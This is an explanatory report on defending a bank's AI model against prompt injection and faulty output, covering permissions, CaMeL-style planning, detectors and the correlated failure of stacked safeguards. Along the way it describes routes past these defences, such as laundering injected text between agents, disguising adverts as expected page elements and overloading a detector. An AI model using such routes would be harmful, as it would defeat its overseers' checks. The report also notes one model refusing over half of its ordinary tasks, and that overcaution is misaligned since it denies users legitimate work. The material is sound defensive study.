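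Builders can also limit where an answer comes from. The loosest method is to retrieve approved documents and tell the model to answer only from them, but the model can still misread a document or add claims that aren't in it. A stricter method uses constrained decoding to let the model cite only documents the search returned. This prevents invented references, but it doesn't ensure the cited document supports the claim.

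In the strictest version, the model only picks the number of an approved answer and a program prints the text, so the assistant can't invent a fee. It can still choose the answer for the wrong account, and the bank can forget to update the text. The list also needs a "none of these" option, because otherwise a customer with an unusual question will receive a confident answer to a different question. Lu and colleagues mention a similar design, in which a guardrail decides whether to use a predefined response.

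A related approach is to have the model write a program once, then test the program and run it without the model. Trooskens and colleagues, several of whom work at the company XY.AI Labs, call this compiled AI. Their system fills in short functions inside templates that people have already tested. Each program must then pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known correct answers.

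On 400 tasks that involved choosing a function and its inputs, 384 programs passed. The other 16 ran without errors but produced wrong values, and the comparison with correct answers caught them before release. Generating a program used about as many tokens as 17 direct requests to the model, and running it used none. The security scan was weaker, since it missed 5 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs.

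Trooskens and colleagues tested the approach on 5,680 scanned invoices. Pure code extracted only 20.3 per cent of the key fields correctly, compared with 80.0 per cent for a model that read each invoice. Names and amounts were especially hard to extract because their position and wording varied between suppliers. A hybrid, in which fixed code called the model only to extract fields, also reached 80.0 per cent.

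The bank could divide the work on refunds in the same way. A model would work out which charge the customer means, and ordinary code would decide whether the rules allow a refund. Trooskens and colleagues describe a similar medical insurance program that sends a case to a person if the model extracts an implausible blood-sugar value. They acknowledge that checking the format cannot catch a value that is wrong but plausible.

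### Permissions and spending limits

With a tool allow-list, an assistant can call only the tools on the list. With a block-list, it can call any tool that isn't listed, including any that the bank adds later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats using a tool and taking a specific action with it as separate permissions, both checked when the assistant acts. For example, the assistant might have permission to call the refund function but not to refund a charge from last year.

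A £25 cap on each refund does not limit the number of refunds, so somebody who tricks the assistant a thousand times can take £25,000. The bank also needs a limit per customer, a cap on total daily refunds and a circuit breaker that suspends refunds if they suddenly become much more frequent.

Such limits are attractive mainly because they don't depend on the model behaving well. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its permission system assuming an attacker fully controlled the model, and recorded no successful data theft in any of AgentDojo's four areas. In a separate test of usefulness, the task completion rate dropped by 13.9 percentage points when the system denied every action that needed approval. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions.

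Permissions can still fail if they are misconfigured. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes an allow-list check that never ran for email tools. It blocked nothing and caused no false refusals, so nobody could have noticed the gap from the attack scores. A builder should therefore attempt a forbidden action and confirm that the system refuses it.

*The Same Zero* also tested AgentDojo's own tool filter, which chooses the tools for a task before the agent reads any outside data. The filter cut the attack success rate from an already low 4.3 per cent to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell sharply, from 86.6 per cent without a defence to 25.0 per cent.

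Results for Progent, a program that gives an agent only the privileges its task requires, vary much more. *INFUSE* (2026) found that Progent cut task completion by 64 to 75 per cent on three of four models. But in *SecureClaw* (2026), Progent completed 59 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, as many as the paper's own system. Part of the difference is probably that *INFUSE* used a command line, where one tool can do almost anything, so a policy has to be very detailed to separate safe commands from dangerous ones.

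### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The most ambitious designs prevent outside text from choosing the agent's actions at all. The best known is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It divides the work between two models, following an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the mechanism, which would work as follows if a customer asked the bank to refund "the duplicate charge in the attached letter":

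1. A planning model reads the customer's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that opens the letter, extracts the shop and date, looks for matching charges and refunds one if there are two.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It passes the letter to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from it inherit the tags.
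4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. The bank could deny any refund to an account number that came from the letter.

If the letter contains an instruction to email the customer's address to a stranger, the planning model never reads it and the program has no step for sending email. The letter can still give a false date, so CaMeL needs the tags and policies as well as the fixed plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking section. In 97 of them, the attack required an action that the plan would never contain. In the other 47, the attack could have succeeded within a normal plan.

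Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection fails when several CaMeL agents work together, a problem they call boundary laundering. One agent reads a poisoned web page and includes the text in a message to another. The second agent treats the message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the attacker's instruction. Multi-CaMeL, their successor to CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and data, which the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter enforces this split.

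They tested the design on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The cost in ordinary tasks, without any attack, was considerable:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
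|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because the benchmark looked like an attack, and this partly explains its low figures. On the other 45, completion fell from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 21 points, with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that its zero attack success rate doesn't show immunity, since the benchmark's attacks are fixed and stronger ones have succeeded against every frontier model in a large competition.

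Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to fix its plan before it had any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without accounting for the change.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the test without any policies on data, so these losses come from the fixed plan alone. Garby and colleagues measured the further losses from policies by running the original CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks, with the policies off and then on. Turning them on reduced the number of completed runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with one model, and from 34 to 18 with another.

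The choice of planning model also makes a large difference to how many tasks CaMeL completes. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), it completed 1.4 per cent of travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3 per cent with o4-mini. *SecureClaw* recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL in 629 attempts, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an alternative that recovers much of the loss. Its planner first practises on simulated data and can declare in advance that a particular untrusted value may reach a protected tool. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with its protection on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data came from cannot distinguish a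 genuine bill from a forged one if both arrive in the same way.

The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a leak when a program skips a step. For example, if a program changes a public value only when the customer's balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is high but carries no tag. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. Randori runs on an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that this kind of leak cannot occur.

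The approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a whole computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long programs with a branch for each situation it might meet, such as a cookie banner. They report that this kept up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance. That figure counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded, which happened in 62 of 109 tasks. The first attempt succeeded in 31 tasks, or 28 per cent. An attacker could also steer the agent down a branch already in the plan by disguising an advertisement as a cookie banner.

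### Whether the restrictions are worth their cost

Advocates of these designs regard filtering as an arms race. Garby and colleagues argue that every detector invites a new evasion, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) objects that prompt-based defences and extra training "provide no formal guarantees". Limiting permissions or fixing the plan in advance stops even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they need an action that the limit or plan rules out. Foerster and colleagues add that people can inspect a complete plan before it runs, which they cannot do with an agent that decides each step as it goes. Advocates would rather lose some known functionality than accept a risk of theft whose size they don't know.

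Critics reply that the guarantee comes from making the system do less. Some useful tasks require outside text to influence an action, as when a customer asks the assistant to pay the amount on an invoice. Garby and colleagues quote the developers of a similar system, who say that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". If the policy blocks half of the bank's tasks, the bank has to hand them to staff or loosen the policy. The restriction may also add little security if it fits the setting badly. *INFUSE* found no clear reduction in attacks from a simplified CaMeL-style gate on a command line, although it did not test the full system.

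Advocates can answer that the loss of usefulness is shrinking as planning models improve, and the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 partly support them. The critics are still right that the loss is large for open-ended work. But the bank's assistant has a narrow job, and the bank can list nearly all of its steps in advance. A fixed plan and tight permissions would probably limit it far less than they limit an agent that runs somebody's computer, and staff could handle unusual requests.

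The bank needs a different safeguard against false answers. If its own approved document states the wrong fee, neither the permissions nor the fixed plan will stop the assistant from repeating it, because the text comes from a trusted source and quoting it is a permitted action.

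## Detecting and correcting faulty output

FINOS's *Model Output Filtering and Sanitisation* requires a bank to validate a model's output before passing it to a customer or another program, and then to redact, encode or reject anything that breaks the bank's policy. Encoding converts special characters so that the next program displays the text instead of running it as code. FINOS does not specify which detector to use.

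### What each detector reads, costs and misses

Exact rules compare the output with fixed patterns or with the bank's own records, and need very little computation. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, suggest them for card numbers, social security numbers and email addresses, which have a set format. A rule can also compare a refund with the disputed charge without error. Rules do badly when a fault depends on meaning. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested keyword rules for prompt injection that caught only 3.5 per cent of attacks and flagged 22.9 per cent of harmless prompts that discussed subjects such as security.

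Trained classifiers work on output much as they do on input, but they require running a small extra model. They also learn misleading associations. Shire and Kim's best classifier wrongly blocked 1.2 per cent of ordinary harmless text and 31.4 per cent of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Most of its false alarms scored above 0.9, so a stricter threshold would not have removed them. The same error could block a bank customer's question about how to recognise a phishing email.

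A classifier can also miss a fault because it sees too little of the conversation. "Yes, that's right" is harmless in reply to a question about opening hours, but it leaks personal information if the question was whether a neighbour lives at a certain address. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the conversation. The new classifier used about 50 per cent more compute.

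A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. Because the model has already computed these, a probe needs little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The overhead in practice is higher than this suggests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's hardware, output fell by 4.8 per cent and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

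Probes can miss a fault in a long text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.1 per cent of attacks. One that added up its highest scores missed none but flagged 82.1 per cent of harmless long prompts. Their preferred design, which takes the highest average score from windows of ten tokens, missed 3.0 per cent of attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless prompts. The bank probably can't use a probe unless it runs the model itself, because suppliers rarely expose activations.

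A second model can act as a judge, checking the reply against a written policy. The bank can change the policy by editing a prompt, without any training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a judge doubles the cost and shares the biases of the model it judges. In *StepShield* (2026), a judge caught 95.4 per cent of misbehaving agents with false alarms on 5.6 per cent of the others, while fixed rules caught 86 per cent with false alarms on 78 per cent.

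Alfano and colleagues found that their probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in long agent sessions, compared with 72.7 per cent for a judge. But this comparison favours the probe, because the same automated procedure labelled both its training data and the test. On a separate set of single requests, the judge caught nearly as many harmful ones as the probe (75.5 against 78.7 per cent) and raised about half as many false alarms.

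A wrong fee contains nothing suspicious, so the bank also has to check claims against sources. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three methods for detecting false statements, only the first of which uses a source:

- **Inference:** A model scores whether the source contradicts each statement. This takes one run per statement. An invented deadline that the source never mentions contradicts nothing, so the bank should require positive support.
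- **Repeated sampling:** The assistant answers the same question several times, and a program compares the answers. This multiplies the cost of generation and misses any error that the assistant makes every time.
- **Verification questions:** A model turns the reply into factual questions, answers them separately and compares the results. This takes several extra calls and can repeat the original misunderstanding.

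They add that people must always evaluate a sample, to establish how often the automatic score is wrong.

Even a perfect check of a reply against the retrieved documents will miss errors caused by gaps in those documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an insurance assistant that wrongly confirms cover because the search didn't retrieve the exclusion clause. It recommends measuring separately whether the search found the information needed and whether the answer follows from what the search found.

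### Thresholds and rare faults

Wherever a detector produces a score, the bank has to set the threshold for an alarm. A lower one catches more faults but also stops more sound replies. Suppose the assistant sends 100,000 replies a month and 200 of them are faulty. The catch rates and false-alarm rates below are assumptions:

| Threshold | Faulty replies | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
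|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 60%, flags 0.1% of sound replies) | 200 | 120 | 80 | 100 | 55% |
| Medium (catches 80%, flags 1%) | 200 | 160 | 40 | 998 | 14% |
| Low (catches 95%, flags 5%) | 200 | 190 | 10 | 4,990 | 4% |
| Medium, if faults are more common | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 980 | 62% |
| Medium, if faults are rarer | 20 | 16 | 4 | 1,000 | 2% |

If 200 of 100,000 replies are faulty, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 998 false alarms, while there can be at most 200 real ones. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the general formula. If π is the share of replies that are faulty, h the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

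When faults are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false, even if it scores well on a benchmark. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that look for fabricated citations. If 2 per cent of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that scored 0.936 out of 1 for ranking attacked runs above normal ones. If 2 per cent of runs were attacked, only 24 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

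The best threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from high to medium prevents 40 misses but adds 898 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 22 times as harmful as a false alarm. Lowering it from medium to low is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 133 times as harmful. The bank should set a separate threshold for each kind of fault, because missing a leaked address may well be more than 133 times as harmful as a false alarm, while missing a wrong opening time is probably less than 22 times as harmful.

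Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. These weights apply to rates rather than to numbers of cases, so they are less lenient towards attackers than they seem. At the bank's fault rate, the same weighting would treat one missed fault as equal to about 50 false alarms, which favours the medium threshold.

The bank can also check fewer decisions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests concentrating checks on high-value ones, where attacks may make up a larger share of cases. It adds that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm leads to a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

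### Corrections, and repairs that go wrong

Blocking withholds the whole reply. It is the safest response to a leak, but every false alarm means a customer loses a sound answer. Redaction removes only the faulty part, such as an account number, so a false alarm does less damage, but it needs a detector that can locate the fault.

The system can have a model rewrite a faulty reply, or it can discard the reply and regenerate it from scratch. Regeneration can fix a random error, but if the search missed the right document, a new attempt will probably repeat the error until the system searches again. A human reviewer can provide outside judgement, but reviewers also make mistakes and have limited time. At three minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 58 hours a month on reviews at the medium threshold and about 259 at the low threshold.

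Rewriting can also make a good reply worse. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how accuracy changes when a model is asked to revise all its answers without new information. Let A be the share of answers that are right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy changes by (1 − A)R − AH.

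Two models in Zhang's study each repaired 35.0 per cent of their wrong answers, but one gained accuracy and the other lost it. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered only 17.4 per cent of school mathematics questions correctly. It gained 25.5 percentage points, even though it changed 19.1 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89.3 per cent of reading questions correctly. It lost 1.1 points, even though it changed only 5.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Correction can lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right, because its right answers far outnumber the wrong ones it could repair.

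A detector limits the damage by sending only flagged replies for repair, but those include the false alarms. Suppose the bank rewrites every flagged reply, and that rewriting fixes 80 per cent of faulty replies and breaks 5 per cent of sound ones:

| Threshold | Faults missed | Faults caught but not fixed | Sound replies broken | Faulty replies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection or correction | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
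| High | 80 | 24 | 5 | 109 |
| Medium | 40 | 32 | 50 | 122 |
| Low | 10 | 38 | 250 | 298 |

The low threshold misses the fewest faults, but it leaves more faulty replies than doing nothing, because the correction spoils sound replies that were wrongly flagged. It makes sense only with a correction that rarely does this, such as showing approved text.

Repeating the repair doesn't solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that accuracy under repeated revision settles at R/(R + H), whatever its starting point. With the bank's assumed rates, repeatedly revising every reply would lower accuracy from 99.8 to about 94 per cent. Regenerating until a reply passes the check also lets some errors through. If the assistant gets a question wrong half the time, it would still give a wrong answer about 17 per cent of the time at the medium threshold.

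### Why irreversible actions need a check beforehand

Some faulty actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the previous state exactly: the system has a full record of that state, whoever undoes the action can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A wrongful refund into an account at the same bank may meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third once the customer spends the money. A leaked address fails as soon as somebody reads it, and deleting the message doesn't help. Restoring an old state can also cause harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased legitimate edits made after the copy was saved.

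If exact restoration is impossible, a second action can sometimes compensate for the first, as when a bank corrects a wrong charge with a credit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) borrows the saga pattern from database engineering, in which each step of a long transaction has a compensating step. It requires explicit authorisation for any action with no compensating action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes completed financial settlements as irreversible. Rollback mechanisms are also rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

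A check that runs after an irreversible action can reveal the harm but cannot prevent it. *Parallax* (2026) therefore recommends human approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems. This can mean many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi's rules would have required approval 1,904 times across 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack. The bank can avoid some of these requests by delaying the action. If it sends refunds in a nightly batch, for example, staff have until the evening to cancel one.

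### How to connect several detectors

The simplest arrangement runs every detector on every reply and stops the reply if any detector flags it. The detectors can run at the same time, so the delay is only as long as the slowest one takes. But the bank pays to run all of them, and false alarms add up. Two detectors that each flag 1 per cent of sound replies can together stop up to 2 per cent of them.

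In a series, each detector receives only what the earlier ones passed. The bank might start with the card-number rule and finish with the judge. If the detectors read the same text and any alarm stops the reply, a series, like the first arrangement, misses only the faults that every detector misses. A series saves little checking when faults are rare, because a first stage that stops 1 per cent of replies leaves 99 per cent for the second. It can also make a later detector look worse than it is, since the easy faults never reach it.

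A cascade saves far more compute by sending only doubtful cases to the later stage. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, a small classifier read everything and passed about 10 per cent to a classifier that used three times as much compute. The total was about 43 per cent (a third plus a tenth) of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. In their final version, a probe that used almost no compute passed on 5.5 per cent, which explains the further eightfold saving they report. The first stage can flag cases on weak evidence because a flag only triggers a check by the next stage. The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of live traffic for refusal.

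A cascade's weakness is that no later stage checks what the first stage clears. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds to control this. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and a judge decides those in between. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes the trade-off in a similar design, where widening the band of uncertain prompts costs more but misses fewer attacks. A wider band isn't always better overall, though, as Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error when the judge saw about 8 per cent of prompts, although the margins of error were wide.

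### Failing open and failing closed

A detector can crash, time out or return an answer that the next program can't read. When this happens, a system that fails open lets the reply through, while one that fails closed stops it. *HydroJEV* (2026), a cascade for detecting attacks and faults in water networks, fails closed. Its fast first stage can dismiss a case as harmless, but if that stage fails to run, the case always goes to review. Waghmare and Sufi's program follows the same principle by assigning any unrecognised action to the strictest class.

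If the system fails closed, the service stops whenever the detector breaks. If the bank's detector were down for 0.5 per cent of the month, failing open would let through only about one extra faulty reply at the medium threshold. That estimate assumes the breakdown is accidental, but an attacker who can overload the detector can choose which request goes unchecked. The bank should therefore fail closed for refunds and personal data. It could fail open for questions about opening hours and fall back to approved text for questions about fees.

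Some failures produce no error message. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an overloaded system may switch to a smaller model or skip the document search, so an outage looks like a drop in quality. It recommends that such systems fail explicitly instead.

### Separating drafting from acceptance

Failing closed is the normal state in the design from *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, where a conventional program must accept each of the model's drafts. For a refund, the program's five checks could work as follows:

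1. Every claim links to evidence, or carries a label as an assumption that a person must approve.
2. The evidence comes from a permitted source, such as the bank's ledger but not a letter the customer uploaded.
3. The draft includes every required step, such as confirming the customer's identity.
4. No claims contradict each other, for instance by describing a charge as both pending and settled.
5. The record identifies the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and any human edits.

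If a draft fails, the program lists the rules it broke. The system can then search for more evidence, have the model redraft or ask a person to correct the draft. The program then checks the draft again, so a bad repair can enter the record only if it passes all five checks. A crash leaves the draft unaccepted.

The paper supports the design with reasoning and worked examples rather than measurements. Since the rules don't test how good the evidence is, the bank would also need a source check or a person to catch a ledger entry unrelated to the charge. The rules can also be wrong: if the bank's contract allows refunds for 90 days and a programmer enters 60, the program will reject every valid claim made after day 60.

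## The probability that every layer fails

No filter, permission check or reviewing model catches every fault, so builders combine several and expect each to catch some of what the others miss. How much this helps depends on how often each layer fails and on whether the layers fail on the same cases.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose the bank runs two detectors on every reply, each with a miss rate of 20 per cent, and stops the reply if either raises an alarm. If they miss faulty replies independently, the second misses 20 per cent of those that get past the first, so 4 per cent get past both. Of 200 faulty replies a month, 8 would reach customers, instead of 40 with one detector. In general, independent layers with miss rates m₁, m₂, …, mₙ have a joint miss rate of m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

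The Swiss cheese model, popularised by the psychologist James Reason, illustrates the same idea. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, its holes are the conditions in which it fails, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The multiplication rule also assumes that the holes in different slices are independent of each other.

The assumption that layers fail independently matters greatly when there are many of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1 per cent of the time with ten that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the combination fails 10 per cent of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

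Nobody could confirm a figure like one in ten billion by testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 test cases without a failure to give 99 per cent confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000. The number of cases rises in proportion as the failure rate falls, so one in ten billion would take about 46 billion. The bank, with 200 faulty replies a month, would need almost two years to collect 4,600. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

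### An example with assumed numbers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the multiplication rule to its example of an insurer's assistant. It assumes that the model refuses 60 per cent of direct injections, which the user types, that an input classifier stops 70 per cent of them and that an output filter stops 50 per cent. The share that succeeds is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06. The same calculation for indirect injections, which arrive in retrieved documents, gives a very different pattern:

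| Layers in place | Direct injections that succeed | Indirect injections that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 40% | 80% |
| Plus an input classifier | 12% | 76% |
| Plus an output filter | 6% | 42% |
| Plus a quarantined model that reads outside text | 6% | 4.2% |

The input classifier misses 95 per cent of indirect injections, so adding it only multiplies the probability that every layer fails by 0.95. The number of layers in a system is therefore a poor measure of its protection against a particular attack.

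The book also reports a simulation of 2,000 requests of each kind, which agrees with the formula to within 1.5 percentage points. This checks only the arithmetic, because the simulation uses the same assumed rates as the formula. If the three layers against direct injection overlapped completely, 30 per cent of attacks would succeed instead of 6 per cent, because the best layer misses 30 per cent on its own.

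### The exact formula for two layers

For two layers that judge the same cases, the joint miss rate is exactly

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second corrects for overlap. The second term is positive if the layers tend to miss the same cases, zero if they are independent, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula holds however the layers work, because it follows from the definition of correlation.

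Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, provides a measured pair, two language-model judges that each missed 59 of 560 actions they should have stopped, or 10.5 per cent. Independence predicts a joint miss rate of 0.105 × 0.105, or 1.1 per cent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.43, so the second term adds 0.43 × 0.094, or about 4.1 percentage points, for a total of 5.2 per cent. With the same two miss rates, other correlations would give:

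| Correlation of misses | Joint miss rate | Share of one layer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 3.0% | 72% |
| 0.43 | 5.2% | 51% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.43, the second judge still halves the number of misses, although an independent judge would have cut them by nine tenths. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note more generally in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer without removing it, as long as that layer stops something the first lets through.

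The multiplication rule underestimates failures by a larger factor as the layers get better. At a correlation of 0.43, two layers that each miss 10.5 per cent of faults let through almost five times as many as the rule predicts. If each misses 1 per cent at the same correlation, the rule predicts that 0.01 per cent will get through, but the true figure is 0.44 per cent, 44 times as high.

Correlations are hard to compare between pairs of layers, because r can reach 1 only if both miss rates are equal. Its maximum is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller rate. If one layer misses 5 per cent of faults and the other 50 per cent, the maximum is 0.23, and at that seemingly mild correlation the weaker layer catches none of the faults the stronger one misses.

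If either miss rate is zero, both terms of the formula are zero and the correlation no longer matters. This is an argument for design measures that remove a hazard completely, such as leaving out the refund function.

With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the probability that every layer fails. Three layers can each miss half of all cases and be independent in every pair, yet all three can miss a quarter of the cases together, or none. If the three were fully independent, they would all miss an eighth. The exact probability is the first layer's miss rate, times the second layer's miss rate on what the first let through, times the third layer's miss rate on what both let through, and so on. The bank can estimate these rates by testing each layer on the faults that got past the earlier ones, or it can count the faults that get past every layer.

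All these rates describe a particular mix of cases. Someone who finds one message that gets past every layer can resend it, so the joint miss rate for that person is close to 100 per cent.

### Why separately built layers miss the same cases

Layers can fail together without influencing each other. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, only one of which has to start. If one pump fails, that suggests harsh conditions, in which the other is more likely to fail too. If each pump fails with probability p, the probability that both fail therefore lies between p², the value for independent failures, and p.

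Software engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides between the outputs. The idea dates from the 1970s, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed mathematically why separate teams are not enough. They defined the difficulty of an input as the probability that a randomly chosen program would fail on it. Even if two programs fail independently on every single input, the probability that both fail on a random input is

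(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, if one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail as well.

The same reasoning applies to the bank's detectors. Suppose 90 per cent of faulty replies are easy to spot and 10 per cent are hard, and each detector misses 3.8 per cent of the easy ones and 71 per cent of the hard ones. Each detector's overall miss rate is then 10.5 per cent. Both detectors miss the same 0.14 per cent of easy cases and the same 50 per cent of hard ones, so the joint miss rate is 5.2 per cent, the same as for Yang's two judges. Differences in difficulty alone can therefore produce a correlation of about 0.43, so a correlation of that size doesn't prove that two layers share a flaw.

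The effect can be much larger if failures are concentrated on a few inputs. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37 per cent, about 110 times what independence predicts. The model seldom gives such figures for a real system, because measuring the difficulty of each input would require many separately written programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* therefore treats the model as conceptual.

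The best-known experiment on this question is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the outputs with those of another, heavily tested program.

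Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program.

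Some of these faults were shared because programmers misunderstood the problem in the same way. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The shared faults found in the preliminary analysis all appeared in programs from both universities, so differences in background did not prevent them.

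Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing removes faults peculiar to one program more easily than those that programs share. If so, improving each layer separately could make the layers' failures more correlated. Reliability engineers use a standard shortcut called the beta factor, the probability that a failure in one component comes with failures in the others from a common cause. They usually treat it as constant, but Littlewood points out that it too may rise as the components improve.

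The experiment was limited to one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The result is less negative than its reputation. Littlewood and colleagues note that failures were about ten times rarer on average with a majority vote of three programs than with a single program, although some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

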